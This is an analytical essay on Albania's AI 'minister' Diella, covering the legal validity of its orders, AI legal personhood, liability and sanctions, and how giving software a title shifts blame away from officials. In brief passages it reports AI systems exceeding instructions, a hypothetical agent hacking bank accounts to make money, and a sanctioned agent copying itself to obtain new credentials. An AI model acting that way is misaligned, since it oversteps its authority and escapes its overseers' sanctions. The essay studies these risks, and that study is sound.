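As an EU candidate, Albania is not yet bound by the GDPR or the AI Act, though it will have to adopt EU rules before it joins. Its 2024 data protection law is modelled on the GDPR. But an Albanian bidder who wants to challenge a score today would do better to rely on the procurement law and the Constitutional Court's statement on AI.

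### An order signed only by "Minister Diella"

Suppose the Albanian government issues an order barring companies less than three years old from hospital tenders. The order stops a two-year-old company from bidding, and its only signature is "Diella, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

Diella is not a minister in law, so the order obviously lacks legal power. To a lawyer, it looks much like the dog catcher's tax demand. But a hospital official might still follow it, and the company would then have to challenge its exclusion. Kerr similarly noted in Pintarich that many invalid decisions have practical effects until a court sets them aside.

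Under the rule against unlawful delegation, a body to which the law gives a power must exercise that power itself unless the law allows it to delegate. This rule is an obstacle if the government argues that someone with the power passed it to Diella. Article 118 of the Albanian Constitution prevents a body authorised by law to issue general rules from delegating that task to another body. It would be odd if that body could instead delegate the task to a program, and the Constitutional Court's statement on AI also suggests that it could not.

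Even if Albanian courts recognised Carltona, it would not help the government either. The government would have to name the minister who had made the order, which would make Diella's signature unnecessary.

Parliament could pass a deeming provision that treated Diella's output as Rama's decision. The provision would need to authorise this kind of order and satisfy the Constitution, and Rama would then be answerable for the rule in law as well as in politics. Without such a law, the simplest remedy is for the minister with legal power over the matter to consider it and sign a new order. The new order would not make the company's earlier exclusion lawful.

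### Could the de facto officer doctrine save the order?

Courts sometimes uphold the acts of a person who was never properly appointed. Under the de facto officer doctrine, members of the public can rely on someone who appears to hold an office, because they can't be expected to check appointment papers before every official act.

In a well-known French case, a local councillor in Montrouge, near Paris, married a number of couples without a proper delegation from the mayor. In 1883 the Court of Cassation upheld the marriages. Annulling them would have punished the couples for the town hall's mistake.

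English courts have applied the same idea to judges. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003), a judge had heard a High Court case without the authorisation he needed. The Court of Appeal upheld his judgment because he and everyone else had believed he was entitled to sit. The doctrine would not protect someone who knew he lacked authority or had deliberately ignored the problem.

The doctrine repairs only faulty appointments, so it could not have validated the detention order in *Adams*. The minister who made that order was properly appointed but too junior to have the power to make it.

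In *Norton v Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that there can be no de facto officer where there is no office to fill. The case concerned bonds that county commissioners in Tennessee had issued under an unconstitutional law, and the bondholder lost. The Albanian court has found that the virtual ministry does not exist in law, so on this reasoning Diella's problem would be more basic than a faulty appointment, because it has no ministry to lead.

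French law can be more flexible in an emergency. When the local authorities fled Saint-Valery-sur-Somme during the German invasion of 1940, a group of residents took over running the town and seized goods from shops to sell to people who needed them. In *Marion* (1948), France's highest administrative court accepted that the residents could act as if they were the council, although nobody had appointed them. But they were human beings doing the work of an existing council in a crisis, and a government that chooses to put an avatar's name on an order can't justify it by saying that its officials have fled.

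The best argument for extending the doctrine to software is that the doctrine exists to protect the public. Someone who relies on an official-looking order is equally innocent whether an improperly appointed human or a program signed it. But if a court upheld the order against young companies, it would protect the government from its own mistake and leave the excluded company worse off. The Constitutional Court's ruling also makes it hard for Albanian officials to claim they honestly believed Diella was a minister.

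As it stands, the doctrine almost certainly can't cover something that is not a person. Courts developed it in cases about people who occupied an office or did its work, and who could have held the office lawfully if the formalities had been met. Meeting the formalities would not qualify Diella, because it is not an adult Albanian citizen and cannot become one.

That answer could still be harsh on someone who benefits from a mistake. If Diella's signature appeared on a letter promising a €50,000 grant, a small business might hire two people before learning that the letter was invalid. It would be in much the same position as Pintarich. A court could protect the business by asking which public body sent the letter and whether that body had the power to award the grant. If it did, the grant would count as that body's decision under Kerr's approach. If it did not, the business could still seek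 compensation from the state for its loss without showing that Diella held any office.

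## Could an AI system be a legal person and hold office?

The Constitutional Court found that Diella has no legal capacity. A parliament could try to change that by statute, since legislatures decide what counts as a legal person and have given that status to companies, universities and a river. But that status would not make Diella eligible to be a minister, and eligibility would not give anyone a way to hold it to account.

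### Personhood, office and accountability

Companies own property, sign contracts and go to court, but countries generally reserve elected office for human beings. In 2010 Murray Hill Inc., a small public relations firm in Maryland, announced a run for the US Congress to mock a Supreme Court ruling that let companies spend freely on election campaigns. State officials refused to register the firm as a voter, a requirement for running in the Republican primary.

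Companies can hold some private offices, such as that of trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, noted that American law allows companies and government bodies to be trustees. He added that companies have human directors and executives.

English law also has the corporation sole, an office that is itself a legal person and is held by a human being. Police and crime commissioners, elected officials who oversee local police forces, hold offices of this kind. If a commissioner takes a ten-year lease on a building and then loses an election, the office still owes the rent, and the successor has to pay it from the office's budget.

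A parliament could create a corporation sole for procurement, give it a budget and let an AI system make its decisions. The corporation could then pay compensation for a mistake even though the AI system was not a legal person. However, someone would still have to instruct the corporation's lawyers and answer questions in parliament, and the statute would have to provide for that person.

Being a legal person doesn't guarantee accountability. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the United Nations was an international legal person and could claim compensation from states. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, causing an outbreak that killed around 10,000 people, but American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has immunity.

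### Solum's artificial trustee

Solum, a law professor, used the example of a trust to make the debate about AI more practical. He imagined a program that invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final investment decisions. In time the program becomes the better investor, so people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice. The trustee now signs papers for thousands of trusts and spends almost no time on each. Eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or prevent embezzlement.

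The invented hospital's committee, which accepted Diella's scores without opening the files, had already become much like the trustee who only signs papers.

An obvious objection to removing the human is that software could not pay for its mistakes. Solum's answer was insurance, which might even cost less than cover for a human trustee. But insurance may not be available for deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. He therefore considered what punishment is for:

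- If the aim is to deter theft, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring.
- If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it makes little sense to say that a trust program deserves anything.
- If the aim is to teach other trustees a lesson, switching off a program would teach them very little.

Solum admitted that a sufficiently intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as insider trading. S P and Kumaraguru's simulation makes that exception look more important now.

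Another objection is that an AI system would lack the judgement to handle unexpected events. Solum used an example from a standard guide to trust law, about a trustee instructed to buy Imperial Russian bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. In 1992 he thought that software able to cope with such surprises was a long way off. A current language model would notice a revolution, so this part of the objection is now much weaker.

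Being fair to people is harder when their interests conflict. Suppose a trust pays income to a widow for life and then passes the capital to her nephew. If she needs expensive care, paying her more leaves less for him, and the trustee has to decide how much is reasonable.

Choices like this are a large part of the work in public office. Unlike a trustee, who follows instructions from whoever set up the trust, a minister helps make the rules for everyone else. People who dislike a minister's choice between shorter hospital queues and lower taxes may still accept it because they can vote the government out. An AI system would not gain the authority to make such choices by being good at the job.

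Solum also considered whether a human who steps in for difficult cases is the real trustee. He thought it strange to say so if the software runs thousands of trusts and has never needed the human. He is right that the software does the work, but a court investigating a loss would want to know whether the human had a duty to supervise the software. Someone with that duty can be at fault even if they never handled the case.

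### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament listed this as a long-term possibility among several options, including compulsory insurance like that for cars, compensation funds, and a register linking each robot to its fund. It also stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

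They addressed civil liability for damage and did not propose that robots hold office. A robot that could pay for an accident would still hold no office from which it could be removed.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the plan for electronic persons. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported in mid-April 2018 that more than 150 experts had signed the letter and considered the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

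UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter, whose signatories rejected every existing model for a robot's legal status. They argued that treating a robot as a natural person would give it rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. A status like a company's would not fit because, unlike a company, a robot has no human beings to represent and direct it. A trust would still need a human trustee. They also disputed the claim that liability for damage by a self-learning robot would be impossible to prove, because they thought it overestimated what robots could do.

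Their argument about human rights is weak. A company is a legal person but has no right to wages, and a legislature could give a robot even fewer rights. The comparison with companies is more persuasive, but it only counts against legal personhood for a robot with no human representatives, and a statute could require a robot to have them.

The signatories had a stronger case on the question of proof. According to RENFORCE Blog, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested at a seminar in Utrecht that May that the human involvement in what a robot does could still be traced. Investigators of Robodebt could likewise identify the officials who had designed the scheme.

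The European Parliament later dropped the idea. Its October 2020 resolution on AI liability stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Would an electronic person shield people from liability?

The most serious worry is that people would use electronic persons to avoid paying for harm. The owner of a risky business could put a robot in charge, keep the profits and leave the robot with no money. Courts can make a company's owners pay for harm the company causes, but they rarely do, and they may not know how to do it with a new kind of legal person.

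The creditors of the International Tin Council had this problem. A group of states had set up the council to stabilise the price of tin, and it borrowed heavily to buy the metal. When the price collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts. The creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that they had no claim against them. The states eventually settled for about £180 million, much less than the council owed.

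A limited liability company also shields its owners. Shareholders can usually lose only what they invested, and legal systems accept this because it encourages people to start businesses. But companies have assets and often insurance, and a lender who distrusts one can ask its owner for a personal guarantee. Their human directors also have something to lose. British courts can disqualify a director for up to 15 years, and can make directors contribute to a company's debts if they kept trading when they should have known it could not survive.

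An electronic person with assets, insurance and directors like a company's would be no worse than a company. It would also be fairly pointless, because anyone who wants that arrangement can form a company to run the software.

Legal personhood could leave someone dealing with the state much worse off, though. In the invented tender, Company A might have recovered its lost profit of 4.6 million lek from the public authorities. Suppose a statute made Diella a legal person with a fund of 1 million lek and made it solely liable for its scores. Company A could then recover no more than 1 million lek, even though the same people had failed to check the same mistake. Parliament could avoid this by keeping the state fully liable alongside Diella, but then the company would gain nothing from Diella's personhood.

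### A river with two human representatives

New Zealand has a legal person that is neither a human nor a company. Under the Te Awa Tupua Act 2017, the Whanganui River has the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. "Te Awa Tupua" means the river as a living whole, from the mountains to the sea. Parliament passed the Act to settle a dispute of more than a century with the river's Māori tribes, who regard the river as an ancestor.

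The river can't sign a contract or speak in court, so the Act created an office called Te Pou Tupua to act in its name and take responsibility for its liabilities. Two people hold the office together. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. The first pair were Dame Tariana Turia, a former minister, and Turama Hawira. If the office-holders hired an engineer for the river and did not pay, the engineer could sue the river, and they would have to respond on its behalf.

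This Act shows that a legislature can supply the humans whom the open letter's signatories said a robot did not have behind it. A similar Albanian law could give Diella two guardians, one nominated by the government and one by the opposition, and require both to appear before parliament and the Public Procurement Commission.

Diella's guardians would have a harder job than the river's representatives, who make the decisions in its name and can explain them. The guardians would have to answer for scores that a language model produced. Without access to AKSHI's logs and the power to overrule the software, they would be no better able to do this than Loi and Spielkamp's public servant with her ranking of job applicants. The river's status also helps protect it from harm, whereas in a tender the bidders need protection from Diella.

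### Personhood one obligation at a time

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, use the example of the river to argue that personhood is a tool rather than a property to be discovered. They treat it as a bundle of obligations that a person owes and is owed. A society can assign these obligations separately, so it could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, and would not first have to establish whether the system is conscious.

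Leibo and colleagues take their other model from maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a claimant can bring a case against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, a court can have the ship sold. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody else to sue.

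For this reason they doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every system would be enough. A sponsor can die, disappear, or argue that the AI's decision was unforeseeable. They suggest registering certain systems and requiring them to hold capital or insurance, so that a court could seize the money or revoke the registration. They compare the capital to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund, and the same kind of cap would leave Company A 3.6 million lek short.

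The paper cites Albania's announcement as a sign that people expect a machine to be free of the relationships and interests that can corrupt an official. It also asks what should happen when a machine in that position makes a mistake.

If a court applied the ship model to Company A's exclusion, Diella would pay from its registered capital and could lose its registration. Leibo and colleagues also describe a system in which responsibility depends on relationships. Under that system, investigators would ask who had supervised Diella and how the supervision had failed, so AKSHI and the hospital's committee could also face consequences.

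This relational approach suits government better. People sue a ship because its owner is out of reach, but AKSHI and the hospital have addresses, budgets and staff, so people can sue them directly. Company A therefore does not need Diella to have its own liability.

### Registering AI systems to a responsible person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes keeping AI systems as property. It treats each system as a "legal object" and uses a registry to tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each system carries machine-readable legal terms, software checks its actions against those terms as they happen, and its authority can be revoked. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical standards can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

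They also reject the excuse that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do. They consider unpredictability itself a foreseeable risk, because agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents. In their view, a responsible public official could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw that authority.

Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot had misled a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

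If Diella were registered this way, Company A could look up the entry to find the public body responsible, presumably AKSHI. If Diella had authority only to compare prices, the software should block it from giving a quality score. But if it had authority to score quality, a check on its authority would probably not catch the misread certificates, because Diella would be doing a permitted task badly.

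The registry would not settle every argument about responsibility either. If the entry named both AKSHI and the hospital, they could still dispute how much of the loss each should bear. Naming a public body also doesn't identify an official who could lose their job. The registry could require each entry to include such an official, much as Australia's drafting guidance calls for a natural person identified by position or title.

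For government systems, this is a better starting point than making the software a legal person, because a claimant still has a defendant who can pay and can find out more quickly who that is.

### US laws against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho's ban took effect in July 2022 and also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 by forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Its ban also covers plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for natural features such as rivers as about personhood for AI.

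Liebman (2026) calls such laws "nonpersonhood statutes" and analyses them in an April article that covers AI, ecology and animal rights. Liebman is a law professor who chairs an animal justice programme at the University of San Francisco.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors. It would hold the people who own, use or develop the systems responsible for harm. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if it has not passed when the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026.

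Laws like Idaho's and Utah's would have made little difference in Albania, because Diella had a title without legal personhood. Idaho's governor could likewise announce an AI adviser, or even an AI minister, without granting it personhood. The Ohio bill's ban on AI systems serving as company directors would at least rule out an American equivalent of SKAI.

Another Utah law from 2024 is more useful in practice to someone with a complaint. It stops a business that breaks certain consumer protection rules from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

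### Which sanctions could work on an AI office-holder?

Damages are the easiest to arrange. A legislature could give the system a fund or require insurance, and the victim would not have to prove intent. With a government system, however, the money would come from taxpayers. Insurance might have more effect on behaviour, because AKSHI would have a reason to fix the software if the insurer charged more after every misread certificate.

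Removing an AI system from office is technically simple, but the fault might survive in its replacement. Leibo and colleagues warn that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm close it and start another. A government could retire the Diella avatar and introduce a new one that runs on the same model and misreads the same scans. For removal to be worthwhile, an independent body would have to test the replacement on the cases that the old system got wrong.

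Dependence on the system is another obstacle. If 40 hospitals used it, switching it off could delay all their tenders, so ministers might be tempted to leave it running even if it was faulty.

Punishment is much less promising. A fine would deter software only if the software had money and acted to keep it. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that sanctions could deter AI systems with property rights, as they deter companies and people, because the systems would have something to lose. This might work for a trading agent, but it would be strange to build a procurement minister this way, because Rama's case for Diella depended on its having no interest in money.

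Engineers can retrain a system to stop making a particular mistake, which achieves reform, one aim of punishment. But they would do the same after an innocent error, so retraining does not express blame. Leibo and colleagues raise the possibility, taken from the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, that some victims might find it satisfying to see a machine punished. Company A's owners would probably find it less satisfying if the officials who had ignored complaints about the software still had their jobs.

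## Does giving a machine a title weaken human accountability?

If people could blame Diella for Company A's exclusion, the officials who had ignored complaints about the software might escape blame. Critics worried about this as soon as Rama announced his AI minister. A defender of the decrees could reply that they strengthened accountability by making Rama responsible for Diella by name. The Constitutional Court's ruling supports a third view, that the title changes nothing in law and matters only because it affects what parliament and the press discuss.

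### The case that the title weakens accountability

Sali Berisha, the opposition leader, asked parliament "Who will control Diella?", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025). The question is fair, though Berisha is himself suspected of awarding public contracts to associates. In the same article, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that entrusting public decisions to a machine ends accountability. A politician takes responsibility for a choice, but people who think a machine is perfect may feel that "we cannot go against its decisions anyway".

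Artan Fuga, the communications professor who complained that the opposition was debating an avatar, saw a danger to parliament. He told DW that Albanians already doubted whether their elections were free and were now hearing that they no longer needed to control the government through parliament because "pure intelligence can do it all".

*Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, an opinion article in European Western Balkans, suggests that after a bad decision the government could present the result as mathematically objective or blame an "algorithmic glitch". These excuses contradict each other, but a government could use them at different times. For example, it might first tell Company A that Diella has no relatives to favour and then, after the missing certificates turned up, say that nobody could have foreseen the error.

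Officials can blame any software for a bad decision, but a title makes the excuse more convincing. If an official says "the system made a mistake", the obvious reply is to ask who runs the system. "The minister made a mistake" sounds like a complete answer, because ministers are supposed to answer for mistakes.

### The case that it makes responsibility clearer

A presidential decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's "functioning", so Albanians have known from the first day who answers for it, whereas Australians had to wait eight years for an inquiry to establish what each minister had done about Robodebt. AKSHI runs many other systems that no presidential decree links to the prime minister. Rama has also staked his reputation on Diella in front of the world's press, so he would find it hard to claim that a junior official had introduced it without his knowledge.

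This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but naming one doesn't require giving a machine a title. The president could have made Rama responsible for "the software that AKSHI uses in public tenders" without calling anything a minister or a ministry. That wording would have been more useful to Company A because it would have specified which task he answers for.

The duty may not last either. It appears in the decree that appointed Rama, so the next prime minister would not necessarily inherit it, even if AKSHI kept the same software.

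### The case that it only changes the conversation

Diella's title did not change who may legally award a tender or who is legally liable for a wrong award, but it did change what people argued about. Opposition members spent more than a year on a case about Diella's status, and it did not produce a list of the tenders in which anyone had used Diella.

The attention also brought scrutiny. Diella had been answering questions on e-Albania for almost eight months before Rama presented it as a minister, and few people abroad had reason to care how it worked. Afterwards, reporters asked about its training data, its code and the people supervising it. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation, warned in Arab News that it "might misinterpret documents, wrongly flag a supplier, or miss signs of collusion", and a parliamentary committee should ask about those failures.

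This third view is right about the law. The extra attention helps accountability if people go on to ask about tenders, but harms it if they keep arguing about whether a machine can be a minister.

### Four explanations for missing or misplaced blame

Researchers have described several ways blame can be misplaced when machines are involved. Some can occur even if the machine only holds a title, while others require it to influence decisions.

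In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People normally blame a machine's operator for harm the operator could have foreseen and prevented. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for the harm that results, which leaves nobody to blame. A title alone can't create this gap, because a machine that makes no decisions can't cause this kind of harm. If Diella did score bids, AKSHI might not be able to predict each mistake, but it could test the system on scanned certificates first. Somebody would also have chosen to use an unpredictable system to exclude bidders, as Blycha and colleagues argue about AI agents.

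The anthropologist Madeleine Elish was concerned about humans who get too much blame. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to a machine takes the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers were responsible for giving them such a poor system.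 In the invented tender, the hospital's committee members would be in the same position as the detective.

In their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe "agency laundering", in which someone with power over a decision hides their part in it by attributing the decision to a process that seems neutral or objective. For example, a school district might say that a formula identified its worst teachers, although the district chose the formula and the cutoff score for dismissal. Courts that use risk scores can avoid this by making clear who is responsible for the decision.

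Rama's claim that Diella has "no cousins" attributes a moral quality to the software. But he is explicitly responsible under the decree, so he would be laundering his agency only if he used the claim to distract from that responsibility.

According to political scientist Christopher Hood, politicians can avoid blame by changing how an event looks, handing the task to someone else, or adopting fixed rules that leave them no decision of their own to defend. Wenzelburger's *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms* applies this idea to American criminal justice. Calling Diella a minister changes how procurement looks, and having it score every bid would be a fixed rule. But a politician who only wanted to avoid blame would have put another minister's name in the decree.

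| Explanation | Who gets the blame | Is a title enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody can fairly take it | No, the system must cause harm that people could not foresee |
| Moral crumple zone | The human nearest to the machine | No, that person must work with a system that affects the result |
| Agency laundering | The machine | Yes, if people believe that the machine decides |
| Blame avoidance | Anyone except the politician | Yes, since the title can distract people or provide an excuse |

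### England's 2020 exam grades

A politician can also blame software that has no title. In March 2020 England's education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. He directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades and keep national results similar to those of earlier years.

Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the predictions and assigned grades by rank, mainly according to the school's past results. Suppose a school had 20 chemistry pupils, and in earlier years 10 per cent of its chemistry pupils had earned an A or better. The top two would get an A or better, even if their teachers had expected five to do so. The model also adjusted somewhat for the pupils' earlier exam results. In very small classes, which are more common in private schools,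 it relied on the teachers' predictions.

On 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places, came out lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the calculated grades, except where they were higher than the teachers' predictions.

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, stepped down on 25 August. The next day Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The government also announced that day that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership. Williamson stayed until a reshuffle in September 2021.

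The model was a formula that kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had asked. The word "mutant" wrongly suggests that the software had changed by itself. Ofqual shared the blame because it designed the formula and approved the results. But its chair, Roger Taylor, told members of Parliament in September that Ofqual had originally advised holding exams with social distancing. People had chosen both the aim and the method, so there was no responsibility gap.

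Johnson's phrase is a clear example of agency laundering, and he used it without having an AI avatar to blame. Two officials left their posts in 2020 while the minister kept his job, whereas in 1954 Dugdale left office and an official was reassigned.

### Do people blame officials less when they follow software?

Johnson presumably hoped that pupils would accept his explanation. Several experiments have tested whether people excuse officials when software is involved, with mixed results.

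Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked around 2,800 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed the judge.

Participants blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale. A judge who rejected advice to imprison the driver received about 6 per cent more blame. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge.

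These effects were small and no longer statistically significant in a follow-up with 1,423 people. The safest conclusion is that blaming the software didn't help. In the follow-up, people who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgement tended to blame the judge more. One participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office".

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for organisations in the Netherlands. The 2,483 people surveyed held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They held a public body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if the algorithm had come from outside. The participants had lived through the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them less willing to accept software as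 an excuse.

When an AI system makes a mistake, a government could blame its supplier's software instead of its own. Albania's government, for example, could attribute a mistake by Diella to OpenAI's language model rather than to AKSHI's workflows.

Other researchers have found that software does reduce blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 people in China about mistakes by government authorities. Respondents assigned less blame when AI had made the decision or helped with it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people were less angry at a company when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to consider the company legally liable. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people escaped guilt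 more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person.

The studies may disagree partly because people were judging different kinds of wrongs. Discrimination makes people angry partly because they suspect prejudice, and they are less likely to suspect it in software. A judge, however, can fail in the duty to decide well without any bad motive. This doesn't explain the Dutch and Chinese results, though. Those studies covered different countries, described different mistakes and asked different questions, so it would be wrong to treat either as the general rule.

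If motive matters, it matters a great deal in procurement, because corruption is largely about motive. A losing bidder might suspect a bribe if three committee members excluded it, but might blame a scanning error if Diella did, even if someone at AKSHI had instructed the system to ignore the second page.

### Where blame goes when the machine cannot take it

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) shows how readily people blame a machine that chooses its own methods. In one experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants gave the system a blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. The story involved no company or public body, so the result only compares blame for the system with blame for a person who gave it a harmless goal.

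Courts can't leave the blame with an AI system, because it has no legal liability. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI caused accidental harm, such as a loss of data. Each person judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the organisation that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

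At first, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. They then had to reassign that fault. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which they had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers calculated it, they moved some of the fault to the victim or the user instead of assigning it all to the organisation that had deployed the system.

Moving fault from an AI system to a victim can reduce the victim's compensation. Suppose a juror assigns the AI system 20 per cent of the fault for a US$100,000 loss, then moves that 20 per cent to the victim. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim loses US$20,000. Under some American rules, a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing.

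Albania's Constitutional Court told the public much the same thing about Diella as the researchers told their jurors. If people had partly blamed Diella for the heating tender, they would now have to blame someone else. They might blame AKSHI or the hospital, but they might also blame Company A for putting three certificates in one file, even though the tender conditions presumably did not forbid it and a human reader would have scrolled down.

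The judge experiments and the mock jury also measured different things. In the judge experiments, people scored the judge and the algorithm separately, so they could blame both as much as they liked. The mock jurors had to divide a fixed total, so any fault they assigned to the machine reduced someone else's share. A newspaper report can blame everyone, but a debate in parliament is more like the jurors' task, because time spent on Diella leaves less for Rama.

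### Would a title or a human face make a difference?

None of these experiments gave an AI system a government title. The mock-jury researchers asked participants how human-like they found the AI systems they use every day, but did not vary how human-like the systems in the cases were. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is closer to the subject. Its participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harm. In one case, a city employee uses AI to summarise public feedback for a memo, but the AI holds no office.

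A talking minister may attract more blame than a nameless program. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may blame software that seems to give reasons for its decisions. Engineers add explanations so that people can find the human responsible, but the explanations might make the software seem responsible instead. People produced the video in which Diella defended its own constitutionality to parliament. An avatar that told Company A "I excluded you because I found only one qualified engineer" would help the company find the error, but it would also make the decision sound like Diella's own.

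Rama's sales pitch may make Albanians less suspicious of Diella before it makes any mistakes. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. When participants first thought about discrimination by human recruiters, they became less worried about discrimination by AI. Rama's mention of cousins similarly reminds Albanians of corrupt officials just before he promotes Diella. The experiment also found that thinking about AI first made people pay more attention to human failings. Neither effect shows whom people would blame after a mistake.

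A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe Company A's exclusion to two groups, calling the software "AKSHI's tender program" for one and "Minister Diella" for the other, and ask both who should explain the mistake and who should lose their job. They would need roughly 600 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the smallest in the judge experiments. Adding versions with and without the sentence that makes Rama responsible would show whether naming him cancels out the effect of the title.

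### Can human officials catch the mistakes?

Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising human supervision. Green examined 41 policies and official documents that call for it. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required a human to have the final say, and some required "meaningful" human oversight without defining it.

Green's review of the evidence found that people often follow wrong advice from software and override good advice. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as they should have. American judges overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the software had recommended for release. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces the problem but does not remove it.

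Green concluded that these policies give people a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who use it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a human would review. A government could make both claims about Diella, and the court's description of it as an "instrument" would make the second claim easier.

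Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found less cause for concern about software. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from software or a human.

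The software had no special power over committee members, but its scores could still serve as a respectable excuse for their prejudices. A member who already distrusted a small company from another city might question Diella's high score for it and accept a low one.

Green suggests that agencies should have to justify a system in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. He also mentions the simple technique of having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. The hospital's committee could count Company A's certificates first and look at Diella's score afterwards. This would take time, but it would have caught the mistake. It would also be fairer to blame the committee members for a wrong decision if the hospital had given them that time.

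### The cases side by side

The table compares the real systems and leaves out the invented tender. "None" under legal power means that the system itself had none.

| System | Legal power | Actual influence | Named human | Forum that acted | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | None | Guides website users; no tender decision known | Rama, by decree | Constitutional Court | None |
| Victoria Shi | None | Reads officials' statements | None, but the foreign minister answers | None | None |
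| ION | None | Summarised public opinion | Ciucă, as its presenter | None | None |
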